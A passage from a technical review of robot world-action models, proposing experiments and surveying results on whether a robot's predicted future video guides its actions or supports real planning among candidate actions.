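Another possible explanation is that people plan step by step but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study with a similar task, simulates such a planner. In a robot, the experimenter can check for slow learning directly by running the predictor alone to see what it predicts will happen to the glass.

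For the mug test, the experimenter glues the glass down, which leaves the picture unchanged. The experimenter then updates the predictor, but not the proposer or the scorer, using a few recordings that start with the arm already beside the glass and show the arm brushing past without a spill. The test is a full reach from the usual starting position. A planner that recomputes its predictions should now take the shorter left-hand route. The comparer should keep making its most typical reach. A future-conditioned policy has no separate predictor to update, because its video generator also determines the route. After training on the new recordings, its videos may correctly show the glass staying upright, but it should still go right about as often as the demonstrators did.

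The system must have some way of finding out about the change. Sun (2026), in *Action Representation for Spatial Generalization in Robot World Models*, gives the example of a simulated robot that peels fruit. The same stroke of the blade can expose the flesh where the peel is thin and leave some peel behind where it is thick. If nothing in the predictor's input reveals the thickness, the predictor receives identical inputs for two different outcomes, y₁ and y₂. When the two are equally common, its average squared error is at least

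‖y₁ − y₂‖² / 4

With outcomes of 0 and 1, the best possible guess is 0.5 and the error is 0.25, however large the network is. A robot that has no information about the glue also can't do better than guess, so if it keeps going right, that isn't evidence against planning.

Another test of whether behaviour depends on an action's effects comes from animal research. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes contingency degradation, in which an animal that has learned to press a lever for food starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. The animal then presses less, although the food is as good as before. The robot equivalent is a change that stops an action from making any difference.

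Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, tested for planning without a separate retraining phase. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials of a two-step task. In each trial, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own pair of options 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time. They then chose an option from that pair, which paid money with a probability that slowly changed over the trials.

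A reward that follows a rare transition helps tell the two strategies apart. Someone who repeats rewarded choices will choose the same symbol again, while someone who uses the structure of the task will tend to switch, because the other symbol leads more often to the place where the reward was. Suppose both pairs had a value of 0.5, and the reward raises the value of the second pair to 0.7. The chosen symbol, which usually leads to the first pair, now has a value of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the other has a value of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. People showed both tendencies. In a model that combined the two strategies, the median weight on planning was 39%.

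A robot could do a version of this task by pushing a ball down one of two ramps, each of which usually leads to a particular tray. But the test works only for a system that learns from one trial to the next, which a WAM with frozen weights doesn't do. For most WAMs, gluing the glass is the more practical test.

### Changing the options

If a system has a list of candidates, the experimenter can add a clearly better one. Suppose all four proposals for reaching the mug pass close to the glass. The experimenter inserts a wide right-hand reach at a random place in the list, and the predictor and scorer process it like the others. A planner should choose it nearly every time. A comparer whose rule has nothing to do with outcomes would choose it about one time in five, and one whose rule favors typical movements might never choose it. A future-conditioned policy has no list, so the test doesn't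 apply. If a planner picks the inserted reach, its failures in normal use are probably due to the proposer.

Varying N, the number of candidates, is easier but less conclusive. A planner's success rate should rise with N as long as the extra candidates include better ones. If each candidate had an independent 50% chance of success and the scorer were perfect, four candidates would raise the success rate from 50% to 94%. If all four always succeeded or failed together, it would stay at 50%. A planner can therefore produce a flat curve. It can also produce a curve that eventually falls, because a larger search is more likely to find an action that the predictor overrates. In simulation, experimenters can separate these cases by resetting the scene and executing every candidate, which shows how much a perfect choice could have raised the success rate.

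Giving an arm two routes, one of which fails only near its end, tests how far ahead a system looks. The left-hand route could be shorter and clear at first but end at a transparent screen that the arm can't pass. Demonstrators never encountered the screen, but the predictor has learned about such screens from other recordings, and the camera can pick up its edge. A future-conditioned policy should take each route about as often as expected from its training, as should a system that compares options but prefers typical movements. A planner should avoid the left-hand route if the collision falls within its prediction horizon.

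The experimenter can then move the screen further away. If the robot looks two seconds ahead, it should avoid the route when the collision is 1.5 seconds away and take it when the collision is three seconds away. If its behaviour changed near the prediction horizon, that would be good evidence that the prediction matters, because the route is just as attractive and still ends in failure. The Pacman levels for Agima, in which eating the nearest food leads to capture, are also forks of this kind.

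The table lists the predictions for ideal versions of the three systems. The trained policy stays the same in every row, except where updating a predictor means updating the video generator.

| Change | Held fixed | Future-conditioned policy | Comparer that ignores consequences | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the predicted future | Scene, instruction, proposals | Actions change, usually for the worse | No change | Loses the benefit of choosing |
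| Corrupt the future | Scene, instruction, proposals | Actions change with the damage | No change | Choices become less reliable |
| Replace the left-hand future with one that ends in a spill | Scene and arm movement | Reaches left | No change | Reaches right |
| Raise the penalty for a spill | Scene, proposals, predictions | No change | No change | Switches to the safer route |
| Glue the glass down and update the predictor | Picture, proposals, values | Keeps the demonstrators' route | No change | Takes the shorter left-hand route |
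| Add a better candidate | Other candidates, scorer | Does not apply | Picks it only if it fits the rule | Picks it |
| Increase N | Proposer, predictor, scorer | Does not apply | May gain by avoiding odd movements | Improves if better candidates appear |
| Make the attractive route fail later | First part of both routes | Follows its training | Follows its rule | Avoids the failure if it looks far enough ahead |

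### Controls for best-of-N

If best-of-N outperforms a single sample, the improvement may be unrelated to predicted consequences. Three controls can help find its source. Each uses the same N candidates and changes only how the system picks one.

Random choice among the candidates should do about as well as the original policy. If it does better, the cause is probably something else in the new setup, such as executing fewer commands before the next decision.

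Another control picks the most typical candidate, the one closest to the others on average. Suppose one sample in ten is a wild movement that always fails, while the rest succeed 60% of the time. A single sample would succeed 54% of the time. Picking the most typical of four candidates would nearly always avoid the wild movements and raise the success rate to almost 60%, without predicting anything about the mug or the glass. A planner needs to beat this control as well as the single sample.

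The strictest control is to withhold the predicted future from the scorer. Researchers can train a second scorer that receives only the present scene and the proposed action. If it does as well as the original, the predicted videos weren't needed for those tasks, although the second scorer may have learned from its training data which actions lead to spills. Alternatively, researchers can keep the original scorer and shuffle the videos among the candidate actions, so that the left-hand reach may be scored on the video predicted for the right-hand reach. If the videos alone determine the scores, the system should then choose at random. If success hardly changes in tasks where the choice matters, the system is probably using something other than the videos to choose. An advantage of shuffling is that every video is still a normal output of the model.

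### What else could explain the result

An altered input can cause a failure simply because it is unlike anything in the training data. An ablation by Zhou and colleagues shows how large this effect may be. They compared versions of their model that received either pure noise or zeros in place of the future frames, neither of which contains any information about the future. On tasks that the model had learned from video without recorded actions, success was 97.2% with noise and 9.8% with zeros. They attribute the gap to the model's pretraining, which included noised video but never zeros. So if a robot fails after an experimenter blanks out its predicted future, that doesn't show that the robot was using the content of that future.

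A sham replacement can help show whether the replacement procedure itself disrupts the robot. The experimenter follows the same procedure as for the bad video, but inserts a different, equally good video of the route the robot was going to take. If the robot fails, the procedure is disruptive. The bad video should also resemble the training data as closely as possible, which is difficult for a policy trained only on successes, since it may never have received a video of a spill.

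Comparisons between separately trained models are also hard to interpret, because training a policy without access to the future can change everything else the network learns. A difference in success therefore doesn't show what the predicted future contributes at run time. Tang and colleagues make this point about their own comparisons, which is why they also intervene on the future inside a single trained policy. Zhou and colleagues match the architecture, data and training budget in their main comparison, which makes other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them all out. Their second experiment better isolates the future's role at run time, because it takes one trained model and changes only how many denoising steps the future receives.

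The choice of hazard also matters, because a robot that avoids a visible glass may have learned to do so from demonstrators who avoided glasses. Changing the glass's colour wouldn't rule this out, since the policy may generalise. A better test uses a danger that no demonstrator had to avoid but that the predictor has learned about from other footage. It also helps to test a familiar hazard that has been glued down, since the demonstrations still favour going around it even though it can no longer be knocked over. If the robot gives the new danger more room and the glued object less, imitation becomes a much less likely explanation.

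### How many trials it takes

Suppose a research group runs the replacement test at the kitchen table. In one condition it inserts a left-hand reach with a clean ending, and in the other it inserts the same reach ending in a spill. Each condition has 30 trials, with the glass and mug returned to the same positions every time. If the systems behave as predicted in nine trials out of ten, the number of left-hand reaches should be roughly as follows:

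| System | After the clean ending | After the spill |
|---|---|---|
| Future-conditioned policy | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Comparer that ignores consequences | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Planner | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

A result of 26 and 24 would fit a future-conditioned policy. The difference of 7 percentage points (95% range about −12 to +25) is consistent with a weak tendency to avoid the spill, but not with a planner that nearly always rejects it. A result of 26 and 4 would fit a planner, with a difference of 73 points (95% range 56 to 91). A result of 26 and 17 would be harder to interpret, because the robot might be rejecting some spills or the unfamiliar video might be disrupting its movements. The group would then need to check the results of the sham replacements and whether the robot picked up the mug by the other route.

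Thirty trials are enough here because the predictions are so far apart. For most comparisons of success rates they aren't. With a true success rate p and n independent trials, the standard error of the measured rate is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.5 and n = 30, the standard error is √(0.25 / 30) = 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 18 points, so a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 32% to 68%. The difference between two such conditions is uncertain by about 25 points either way.

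Tests on real robots often have about 30 trials per task, as Zhou and colleagues' do. In simulation, *GreenWAM* compares success with and without visual prediction using 20 trials per task, so for a task with a success rate near 50%, the difference is uncertain by about 31 points either way. Averaging over 50 tasks would give 1,000 trials per version and reduce the uncertainty in the average difference to about 4 points, but it wouldn't show which tasks benefited.

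Measuring small gains from best-of-N takes far more trials than measuring large ones. At 50% success, measuring a difference between two conditions to within 10 points takes about 190 trials per condition. The best visual scorer that Yuan and colleagues tested on Cosmos Policy gained 0.8 points over a single sample, and measuring that gain to within 0.8 points would take about 27,000 independent trials per condition. Simulators can reduce this number by running both conditions from the same starting states with the same random numbers, which cancels much of the variation. On a real robot, trials on the same table with the same lighting may share the same problems, which can make the true uncertainty larger than a formula for independent trials suggests.

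## Evidence on whether the predicted future steers the action

Ye and colleagues traced most of DreamZero's failures to its generated video and concluded that better video should give better actions. Zhou and colleagues cite DreamZero and LingBot-VA for the more general claim that success rises and falls with the quality of the generated future. We'd expect this if a robot carries out whatever its video shows, but a shared cause could also explain it. DreamZero produces both video and actions with one network from the same camera image, so if the network mistakes a glass for a mug, both will be wrong, even if neither influences the other. A shared mistake could also explain the finding in *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) that gaps between the predicted and the real future often accompany errors such as failed grasps and misplaced objects. To find out whether the predicted future steers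 the action, researchers have to remove or alter the prediction.

### Removing the video at run time

In March 2026, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, asked whether a WAM needs to generate video at run time at all. (This is a different team from the Yuan and colleagues who tested scorers on Cosmos Policy.) They built four versions of one policy, each combining the video generator Wan2.2, which has 5 billion parameters, with an action network of 1 billion:

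- **Fast-WAM** learns to predict video during training, but its action network can't read the future frames. At run time the computer leaves those frames out and runs the video network once, on the current image.
- **Fast-WAM-Joint** denoises video and action together, as DreamZero does.
- **Fast-WAM-IDM** generates the video first and then the action, as UniPi does.
- **Fast-WAM without video training** has the same design as Fast-WAM but learns only to predict actions from the robot recordings. It still starts from the pretrained generator.

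| Version | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Fast-WAM-Joint | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Fast-WAM-IDM | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | 93.5% | 83.8% |

Leaving out the predicted future at run time lowered scores by at most 0.9 points on LIBERO and did not lower them on RoboTwin. Leaving out video prediction during training lowered scores by 4 points on LIBERO and 8 on RoboTwin. The pattern was similar for a real robot folding towels after training on 60 hours of demonstrations. The version trained without video prediction succeeded in only 10% of trials, while the other three did far better and had fairly similar results. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 810 for Fast-WAM-IDM. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be valuable mainly because it improves what the network learns.

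Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On RoboTwin, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 93.5% of trials, while the two versions that generate video succeeded in 51% and 53.5%. Fast-WAM moved a stapler onto a pad in 70.5% of trials, and the other two did so in 83% and 87%. With 200 trials per task, these gaps are too large to be chance variation between trials, although retraining the models might change them. So the predicted future may well affect the action on many tasks, helping on some and hurting on others, with little effect on the average.

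A policy like Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video but doesn't generate the future at run time, is called a latent WAM. An explicit WAM generates the future at run time and lets the action depend on it. Like Fast-WAM, GigaWorld-Policy can act without generating the future. Zhou and colleagues class it as a latent WAM, while *Utility-WAM* (2026) describes its video generation as optional. Both descriptions fit the structure that Tang and colleagues attribute to it, in which the model predicts the video from the action. The action then can't depend on the video, so skipping the video doesn't change the action.

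Fast-WAM's simulated tests are limited because both benchmarks measure performance in distribution. This is true even of RoboTwin's randomised scenes, since the training data included such scenes. In a familiar scene, the current image may be enough to determine the right movement, in which case a predicted future adds little.

### Unfamiliar conditions

In September, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison under conditions that differ from the training data. Their explicit WAM is Fast-WAM-Joint and their latent WAM is Fast-WAM. The two have the same pretrained generator, data and training budget, and differ only in whether the action network can read the part of the video network that handles future frames.

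| Test | Explicit WAM | Latent WAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.75% | 96.85% | 0.90 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72% | 53.75% | 13.97 |
| LIBERO, trained on 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% | 8.45 |
| Held-out tasks, no data about them | 6.25% | 2.10% | 4.15 |
| Held-out tasks, shown only in video | 69.90% | 5.90% | 64.00 |

The last two rows show each model's results when trained on three of LIBERO's four suites and tested on the fourth, with each suite held out in turn. In the last row, the video network also trained on videos of the held-out tasks, without the motor commands.

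The 64-point gap is the clearest evidence so far that a predicted future can steer a robot. The explicit WAM learned from video what the new tasks look like when someone does them, and its action network had already learned from other tasks how to turn visible movement into commands. The latent WAM trained on the same videos, but it probably learned to use them mainly for generating future frames, a step it skips at run time.

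This is also how a future-conditioned policy should behave, and it requires no comparison between one action and another.

The result held up in other settings. On RoboTwin tasks shown only in video, the explicit WAM succeeded in 47.3% of trials and the latent one in 4.8%. Zhou and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot, scoring each trial by the share of sub-goals it completed. In familiar conditions, the explicit WAM scored 87.0% and the latent one 87.6%. After changes to the lighting, layout or background, the explicit WAM scored 68.3% and the latent one 25.2%.

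Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar gap in August, in *Faster-WAM*. On LIBERO-Plus, their version of Fast-WAM-Joint succeeded in 66.3% of trials and Fast-WAM in 49.1%. Both teams used the same design and generator, so this confirms the result for that design but doesn't show that it holds for very different WAMs. The paper's own model, Faster-WAM, reached 73.6%. It fell to 51.0% when retrained without future frames, so nearly all of its lead over Fast-WAM came from those frames. When a real robot had to pick strawberries under new lighting, against new backgrounds or among unfamiliar objects, Fast-WAM averaged 45.6% success across the three changes, Fast-WAM-Joint 55.6% and Faster-WAM 71.1%. With roughly 90 trials per model, the gap between Fast-WAM and Fast-WAM-Joint could be chance, but the gap between Fast-WAM and Faster-WAM is too large for that.

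Fast-WAM's results are consistent with the later ones, because the predicted future helps little in scenes the training data already covers but a good deal in scenes it doesn't.

### One pass over pure noise

An explicit WAM normally denoises its future frames in about ten steps. To find out which steps matter, Zhou and colleagues ran the video network of one trained explicit WAM for only the first few steps, then held its activations fixed while the action network finished its own denoising. They used LIBERO's spatial suite and did no retraining.

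Almost all the benefit came from the first of the ten passes, when the future frames were still pure noise. With this pass alone, the explicit WAM outperformed the latent one by 26.4 points under altered conditions and by 8.2 with few demonstrations. On held-out tasks, it was ahead by 13.4 points without video and by 89.8 with video. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points in any of these settings, and they made performance slightly worse under altered conditions.

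Noise can help even though it contains no information about the future. It fills the positions where future frames belong, and the video network is trained to replace it with a likely continuation. To do that, the network must use the current image and the instruction to predict what is likely to happen. Its activations encode this prediction, and the action network takes them as input.

The training formula gives some idea of what the result contains. At pure noise the network receives ε and learns to output ε − y, where y is the clean clip. Since ε is independent of y, the output with the smallest average squared error is

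ε − E[y | o, l]

Subtracting this output from ε leaves E[y | o, l], the average of all the clips that could follow. Suppose one number in the compressed clip is 1 when the glass is still upright at the end and 0 when it has fallen. If 10% of demonstrations end in a spill, the network's estimate is 0.9. This estimate averages over all the ways people reach for the mug, so it doesn't separate the result of going left from the result of going right. The network's inner activations may hold more detail than its final output, but the training objective doesn't require them to represent the two routes separately.

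The video network finishes its only pass before the action chunk is generated, and its activations stay fixed while the commands are denoised, so they can't be a prediction of what those particular commands would do. In Faster-WAM, which also runs its video network once over noise, the video network has no access to the commands at all. Designs that can't check the consequences of an action before taking it keep nearly all the benefit of a predicted future. Any planning would have to happen inside the action network, using features that contained the results of several possible actions.

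The future frames give the network more room to compute, but that extra room alone seems to add very little. Zhou and colleagues trained one version with zeros in place of the noise and another with learned numbers. On the spatial tasks shown only in video, the latent WAM, which has no future frames, succeeded in 6.2% of trials. The version with zeros did little better, and the one with learned numbers reached 10.6%. With ten demonstrations per task, both again did little better than the latent WAM.

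Simple-WAM, which Zhou and colleagues built on this finding, receives pure noise at run time and in about half of its training examples. It reached 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 67.7% for the explicit WAM, and took 75 milliseconds per action chunk instead of the explicit WAM's 287. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a changed camera view can spoil a generated video but not pure noise. That may explain part of the gain, but the extra training at pure noise also helped. In a test on the spatial suite, a Simple-WAM without it averaged 90.8% over three settings, compared with 94.2% for the standard version. Zhou and colleagues also cite *Keep the future, drop the rollout*, which introduces a method called RIFT and whose title describes the same approach.

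These results and the claim that better video gives better actions could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A generator that makes better videos probably also makes better predictions on its first pass, and the robot could benefit from those without a finished video. The small comparison between DreamZero and its single-step version, DreamZero-Flash, doesn't settle whether the extra steps matter. Zhou and colleagues note that they tested only a 5-billion-parameter generator with no large-scale pretraining on robot data, so a larger or differently trained WAM might make more use of a finished video.

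Predictive features can steer the action only if the action network can use them. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026), the paper behind ForeWAM, found in a controlled study on LIBERO-Plus that a policy needs both access to the features at the future frames and training that makes those features emphasise changes relevant to control. Without that access, the training gave only a marginal gain. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) examined WAMs that drop the future at run time and found that their visual layers still contain a lot of information about it. This information has little influence on the commands because it lies mostly at right angles to the directions that the action network reads. A probe could therefore find a prediction in the robot's activations that has almost no effect on its actions.

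The self-driving system in *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models* (2026) goes further than these robot policies. It drafts an action, predicts a future that takes the draft into account, and uses the prediction to refine the action. Its driving score fell from 87.9 to 81.6 without the link from prediction to action, and to 84.9 without the link from action to prediction. The second drop suggests that predicting the results of the car's own draft helped. The system is closer to planning than anything in Simple-WAM, but an improved score doesn't show that it would abandon a draft because the predicted outcome was bad.

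### Noise and reversed order

Tang and colleagues also compared two matched pairs of policies that differ in whether the action network has access to the generated future. Access raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16.1 and 14.9 points, but lowered it by 2.3 and 4.0 points on RoboCasa-GR1, where test conditions resemble the training data. This supports the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' results and suggests that access to the generated future can slightly lower success in familiar scenes.

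The next experiment altered the future inside trained policies that could read it. The strongest corruption, a mixture that was half noise, changed the predicted actions by less than 1% and barely affected success. Reversing the order of the future had a much larger effect, changing the actions by about 2.4% and lowering success by 6 to 11 points on RoboCasa-GR1. Out of distribution, it changed the actions by 13% to 14% and lowered success by 24 to 32 points.

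This is direct evidence that the generated future influences the action at run time, because everything else, including the network and the scene, stayed the same. It also supports the idea that a robot relies more on its prediction when the scene is unfamiliar. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies mainly use the order of events and largely tolerate errors in the exact content.

That conclusion may go too far. A network that learns by denoising is trained on future frames at many noise levels, including half-noised ones. It can also use the current image and the instruction, which the experiment left intact, to recover much of what the noise hides. Zhou and colleagues' result with pure noise is consistent with this. A policy that tolerates noise may therefore still depend on what the video shows, because it can reconstruct the missing content. Reversed frames, however, give the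 network clear but false information, which it was never trained to correct.

Swapping the two parts of the future produces a sequence that runs from the end of a movement to its beginning. This is very unlike the training data, which could explain some of the fall in success. Tang and colleagues measured how far the commands moved, but not whether the robot tried to carry out the events in the swapped order.

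They also used real-robot recordings from DROID to test whether the generated future helps a model predict actions. A model that interleaves video and action predicted 53.8% of the numbers in the held-out commands to within a small margin, compared with 51.8% for a model whose actions couldn't use the generated future. The test compared predictions with recorded commands and didn't run them on a robot, so it is weak evidence of success in practice.

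### What the action network reads

In *Making Foresight Actionable*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that their WAM could generate a plausible video of a humanoid robot's hand reaching for the right object while the commands sent the hand to the wrong place.

They first looked at attention, the mechanism by which the action network draws on different parts of the video network's activations. When the instruction was to put a banana in a box, much of the attention went to the robot's motionless left hand and the table, and too little to the place where the right hand would meet the banana. Because attention doesn't show whether the information a network draws on changes its output, they then replaced the activations for one small region at a time with zeros or an average value, and measured how much the predicted action changed. In one example, the region with the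 most influence was a person standing in the background.

Their measurements are less striking than that example. When they used average values for the disturbance, disturbing the contact area around the hand and object changed the action 8.4 times as much as disturbing the background. The ratio was 1.95 with zeros and 0.99 when they shuffled the activations. So the original policy relied on the contact area according to some of these tests, but the ratio depended heavily on the type of disturbance.

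To improve the policy, Qiu and colleagues trained one layer of the video network to match the features of DINOv2, an image model that represents objects and surfaces more consistently. The ratios rose slightly, to 10.3 with average values and 2.8 with zeros, while success in familiar conditions rose from 34% to 80%. This gain came from reorganising the features for the action network, which supports the view that a good prediction can still be hard to use. But the action network can't rely on object features alone. When the researchers gave it only the layer that matched DINOv2, it failed every trial on a task that involved opening a steamer and moving a bun.

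This system can produce a good video and a bad action together because its action network reads activations from one pass over pure noise and never receives the finished video. Such a case is therefore not evidence that the robot predicted the right future and then ignored it, and a plausible video is not the reason for a successful movement.

### Which parts of a task use the future

A robot may need its prediction at only some points in a task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials of five long tasks, such as packing objects and handing over a plate, on a real two-armed robot. They compared a version of Fast-WAM-Joint with one whose action network couldn't read the future frames, and sorted the failures by task stage.

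When the policy had the predicted future, a larger share of its remaining failures came during grasping and placing, and a smaller share came earlier, while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it. Because these are shares of failures and not failure rates, the shift does not necessarily mean that the robot got worse at grasping. A robot that completes the approach more often also has more chances to fail at the grasp.

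Zhu and colleagues therefore also disturbed the near, middle and distant parts of the predicted future separately. Searching and approaching suffered more from changes to the middle and distant parts, whereas grasping, placing and handing over suffered more from changes to the near part. This makes sense if the predicted future guides the arm to roughly the right place, while the final centimetres of movement depend on current conditions. *Utility-WAM* similarly warns that predicted futures can harm precise steps, and its method generates them selectively.

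In the mug example, the robot chooses its route as it approaches the mug. These results suggest that the predicted future has considerable influence at that stage, so an experimenter should alter it then. Altering it after the fingers reach the handle might have little effect, even if the policy relied on the video to choose the route.

### A different future

These experiments don't show whether predicting a bad outcome would make a robot choose another action, because none of them gives the robot a clear, coherent video of its own movement ending badly. Adding noise to a video of a clean reach doesn't make it show a spill, and reversing the video only puts the same events in the wrong order.

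Pai and colleagues' experiment with mimic-video is a closer test because it gave the action decoder a different future, recorded from an expert. But that future shows the right thing to do, so a planner would have no reason to reject it, and a policy that only copies it would also succeed.

In some of DreamZero's mistakes, such as passing the marker from hand to hand, the predicted video is also wrong. The policy appears to follow its video, but the same network produces both the video and the commands, so it could have misunderstood the instruction before generating either. An experimenter could rule out that explanation by inserting the wrong video.

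In their survey, Wang and colleagues list decoding an action from an imagined future separately from selecting an action by its value, and point out that a planner and an action decoder depend on different properties of a prediction. Zhou and colleagues' results on tasks shown only in video are good evidence for decoding, but no evidence for selection by value.

### Comparisons with vision-language-action models

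WAMs often do better than VLAs, but this doesn't show that they plan, because a policy can beat a strong VLA without using a predicted future. Fast-WAM generates no future at run time, yet it succeeded in 91.8% of trials on RoboTwin, compared with 79.8% for the VLA π0.5. A version that never learned to predict video from robot recordings still reached 83.8%.

The two kinds of model also differ in their pretraining, and predicting video gives a network more to learn from each recording. When Tang and colleagues added video prediction to the training of an otherwise unchanged policy, its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 78.0% to 81.2%. On RoboCasa-GR1, however, training on actions alone worked best. Adding video prediction can help or hurt performance in these ways even if the robot doesn't compare possible actions.

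VLAs also sometimes outperform WAMs. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 succeeded in 84.4% of trials, Simple-WAM in 79.5% and the explicit WAM LingBot-VA in 70.5%. With only ten demonstrations per task on RoboTwin, π0.5 reached 33.9% and LingBot-VA 3.9%. Whether a WAM beats a VLA is not evidence of whether it plans. π0.5 had already trained on a large amount of robot data, unlike the researchers' own models, and LingBot-VA's weak result with ten demonstrations may have had many causes.

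Learning from video without motor commands seems to be the advantage most specific to WAMs. π0.5 can't learn this way, so it stayed at 9.4% on the held-out LIBERO tasks, while LingBot-VA reached 71.1% and Simple-WAM 73.6%. The latent WAM also trained on the videos but reached only 5.9%. The difference came from the action network's access to an expected future, and a policy that only acts on that future can gain all of this advantage.

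## Evidence from systems that choose among candidate actions

Several teams have added a step to a working policy, often one built on a large video model, to compare candidate actions before the robot moves. They usually report the gain over the same policy without that step. This gain is weak evidence of planning unless the researchers also ran controls, such as choosing a candidate at random.

### Cosmos Policy

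*Cosmos Policy* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, January 2026) is the most informative case because one design runs both with and without planning. It starts from an NVIDIA video generator with 2 billion parameters and leaves the architecture unchanged. It inserts the robot's joint readings, the action chunk and a predicted value into the compressed video as extra frames, each filled with copies of the relevant numbers. The resulting sequence contains, in order, the present state s, the action chunk a, the state s′ at the end of the chunk, and the value V(s′) of that state. The value is the robot's expected final score, discounted by the time it still needs. The model doesn't generate the moments between s and s′.

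During training, the network receives different parts of this sequence. In half of each batch, it receives only the present state and produces the rest, so it learns to act as a policy. In a quarter, it also receives the action, so it learns to act as an action-conditioned world model. In the last quarter, it receives everything except the value, which it learns to predict. Without planning, the network denoises the action, future and value together, and the robot uses only the action. In this mode, Cosmos Policy is a WAM like those in earlier sections, and it succeeded in 98.5% of trials on LIBERO.

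Prediction helps a great deal even in this mode, where the model doesn't compare candidate actions. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks for one arm, a version trained only to produce actions succeeded in 44.4% of trials. Training it to predict the future state as well raised that to 62.5%, and the full model reached 67.1%.

Planning required more data than the demonstrations for the real two-armed robot, an ALOHA. These contained no failures, and in one example the world model trained on them did not predict that the gripper would lose its hold on the slider of a ziploc bag. Kim and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on 648 recorded attempts by robot policies, including failures. They had 505 of these from earlier tests of five policies, and collected another 143 with Cosmos Policy on the ziploc task, where a difference of a millimetre can decide whether an attempt succeeds.

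The system then uses two checkpoints, or saved versions of the network. The original proposes actions, and the fine-tuned one predicts and scores their outcomes. Kim and colleagues keep the original as the proposer so that the fine-tuned model has learned from the behaviour of the policy it evaluates. However, only some of its training data came from that policy. Cosmos Policy produced 244 of the 648 attempts, and four other policies produced 101 each.

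A decision runs as follows:

1. The policy checkpoint denoises eight action chunks from different random noise, one on each of eight GPUs.
2. The planning checkpoint predicts the resulting state three times for each chunk.
3. It predicts the value of each of those states five times, which gives 15 values per chunk.
4. The computer checks whether most of the 15 values indicate success or failure, and averages only the values on the majority side.
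5. The robot executes the whole chunk with the highest average, which takes two seconds.

The averaging rule keeps a few stray predictions from distorting the score, but it can also hide risk. Suppose nine of the 15 values for a left-hand reach are 0.9 and the other six are 0.1. An ordinary average would be 0.58, while this rule gives 0.9, the same score as a reach for which all 15 values are 0.9. If the low values are model errors, the rule improves the score. If they reflect a real 40% chance of knocking over the glass, the robot will take that risk, much as a policy conditioned on success does.

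### What produced the gain in Cosmos Policy

Kim and colleagues tested planning from difficult starting positions on the two hardest ALOHA tasks, collecting scattered candies in a bowl and putting a candy into a ziploc bag. Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points. The score measures how much of the task the robot completes. For example, each candy in the bowl earns 20 points.

The paper's text doesn't state how many trials this comparison used. The main tests of the two tasks used 25 and 26 trials. If the planning test used about as many, and scores had a standard deviation of 30 points across trials, the standard error of the average gain would be about 6 points. A gain of 12.5 points would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

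The most useful control replaced V(s′), the value of the predicted state, with Q(s, a), which the model computes from the present state and the action without predicting a future. Choosing by V(s′) gave the higher overall score. For this test, the researchers had hidden the present state and the action from the V scorer, so its information about each candidate had to come from the predicted state. Cosmos Policy with planning therefore meets the prediction condition by construction. It can also meet the value condition, because the predicted state includes images that another scorer can evaluate differently.

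This is good evidence that predicted outcomes helped, but they may not account for the whole gain, because Kim and colleagues report no test of choosing chunks at random or picking the most typical one. They suspect that Q overfitted, since 648 attempts are few for learning the value of every combination of scene and action. Predicting the state first may just make better use of limited data, in which case Q could catch up with more data.

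Yuan and colleagues gained almost nothing in simulation by ranking Cosmos Policy's samples on how good the predicted images looked. Kim and colleagues gained more, using a scorer trained on the results of real attempts and a predictor trained on failures. Those differences in training may explain the larger gain, but the tasks also differed, so these two results aren't enough to identify the cause.

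Cosmos Policy compares outcomes only one chunk ahead. *STORM* (2025) describes a deeper search, in which a VLA proposes actions and a generative world model simulates them inside a Monte Carlo tree search. In a qualitative check, the simulated frames matched the main changes in the real execution of the same actions. That supports the accuracy of the predictor, but a match for one action doesn't show that the search picks better actions.

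### Comparing only when the candidates look unusual

*τ0-WM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs a policy with a simulator, both built on a video generator with 5 billion parameters. (This is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who compared explicit and latent WAMs.) The simulator takes a candidate action chunk, predicts the video that would follow, and scores task progress at each moment of that video. Its training data included many failures and recoveries, with negative scores for failed stages, so it could learn to tell useful movements from merely plausible ones.

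The robot uses the simulator for only some decisions. The policy first proposes four chunks. The computer adds noise back to each one and measures how accurately the policy's network can remove it. A small error means the chunk is typical of what the policy has learned. If the most typical chunk passes a threshold, the robot executes it without predicting its consequences.

If it doesn't pass, the simulator predicts all four outcomes and the computer selects the one with the highest progress score. The policy then receives the selected future as an extra input and generates a new chunk to fit it. The robot executes this new chunk instead of the one that matched the selected future, and the simulator never checks it. This is a mixed case because the system compares several predicted futures, then acts on the best one as a future-conditioned policy would.

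Zhou and colleagues tested this on two real-world tasks, with 20 runs each and no second attempts:

| Method | Tissue into box | Pen into box | Successes in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 55% | 30% | 17 |
| Most typical of four | 65% | 35% | 20 |
| Most typical, with the simulator as backup | 70% | 50% | 24 |

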